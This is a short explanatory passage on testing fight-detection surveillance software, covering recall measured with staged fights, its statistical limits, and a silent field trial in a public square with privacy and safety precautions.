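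Recall is harder to measure because real fights are rare. If one clip in 10,000 shows a fight, testers would have to watch about 14 hours of video to find one. Actors could stage 100 fights instead. If the software found 80 of them, its true recall for fights like these would probably be between 71% and 87%. Staged fights may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the test could justify rejecting a poor system but couldn't prove that a good one will work.

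A laboratory test also cannot show how well the software will work in a particular square, with its own lighting, trees and people. The police could run it there for a few weeks with the alarms silenced, while independent testers compared its results with the video. This would still analyse passers-by without their consent, so the testers should delete the footage once they have counted the errors. Someone would also need to watch the square by ordinary means during the test, in case a silenced alarm was about a person who needed help.
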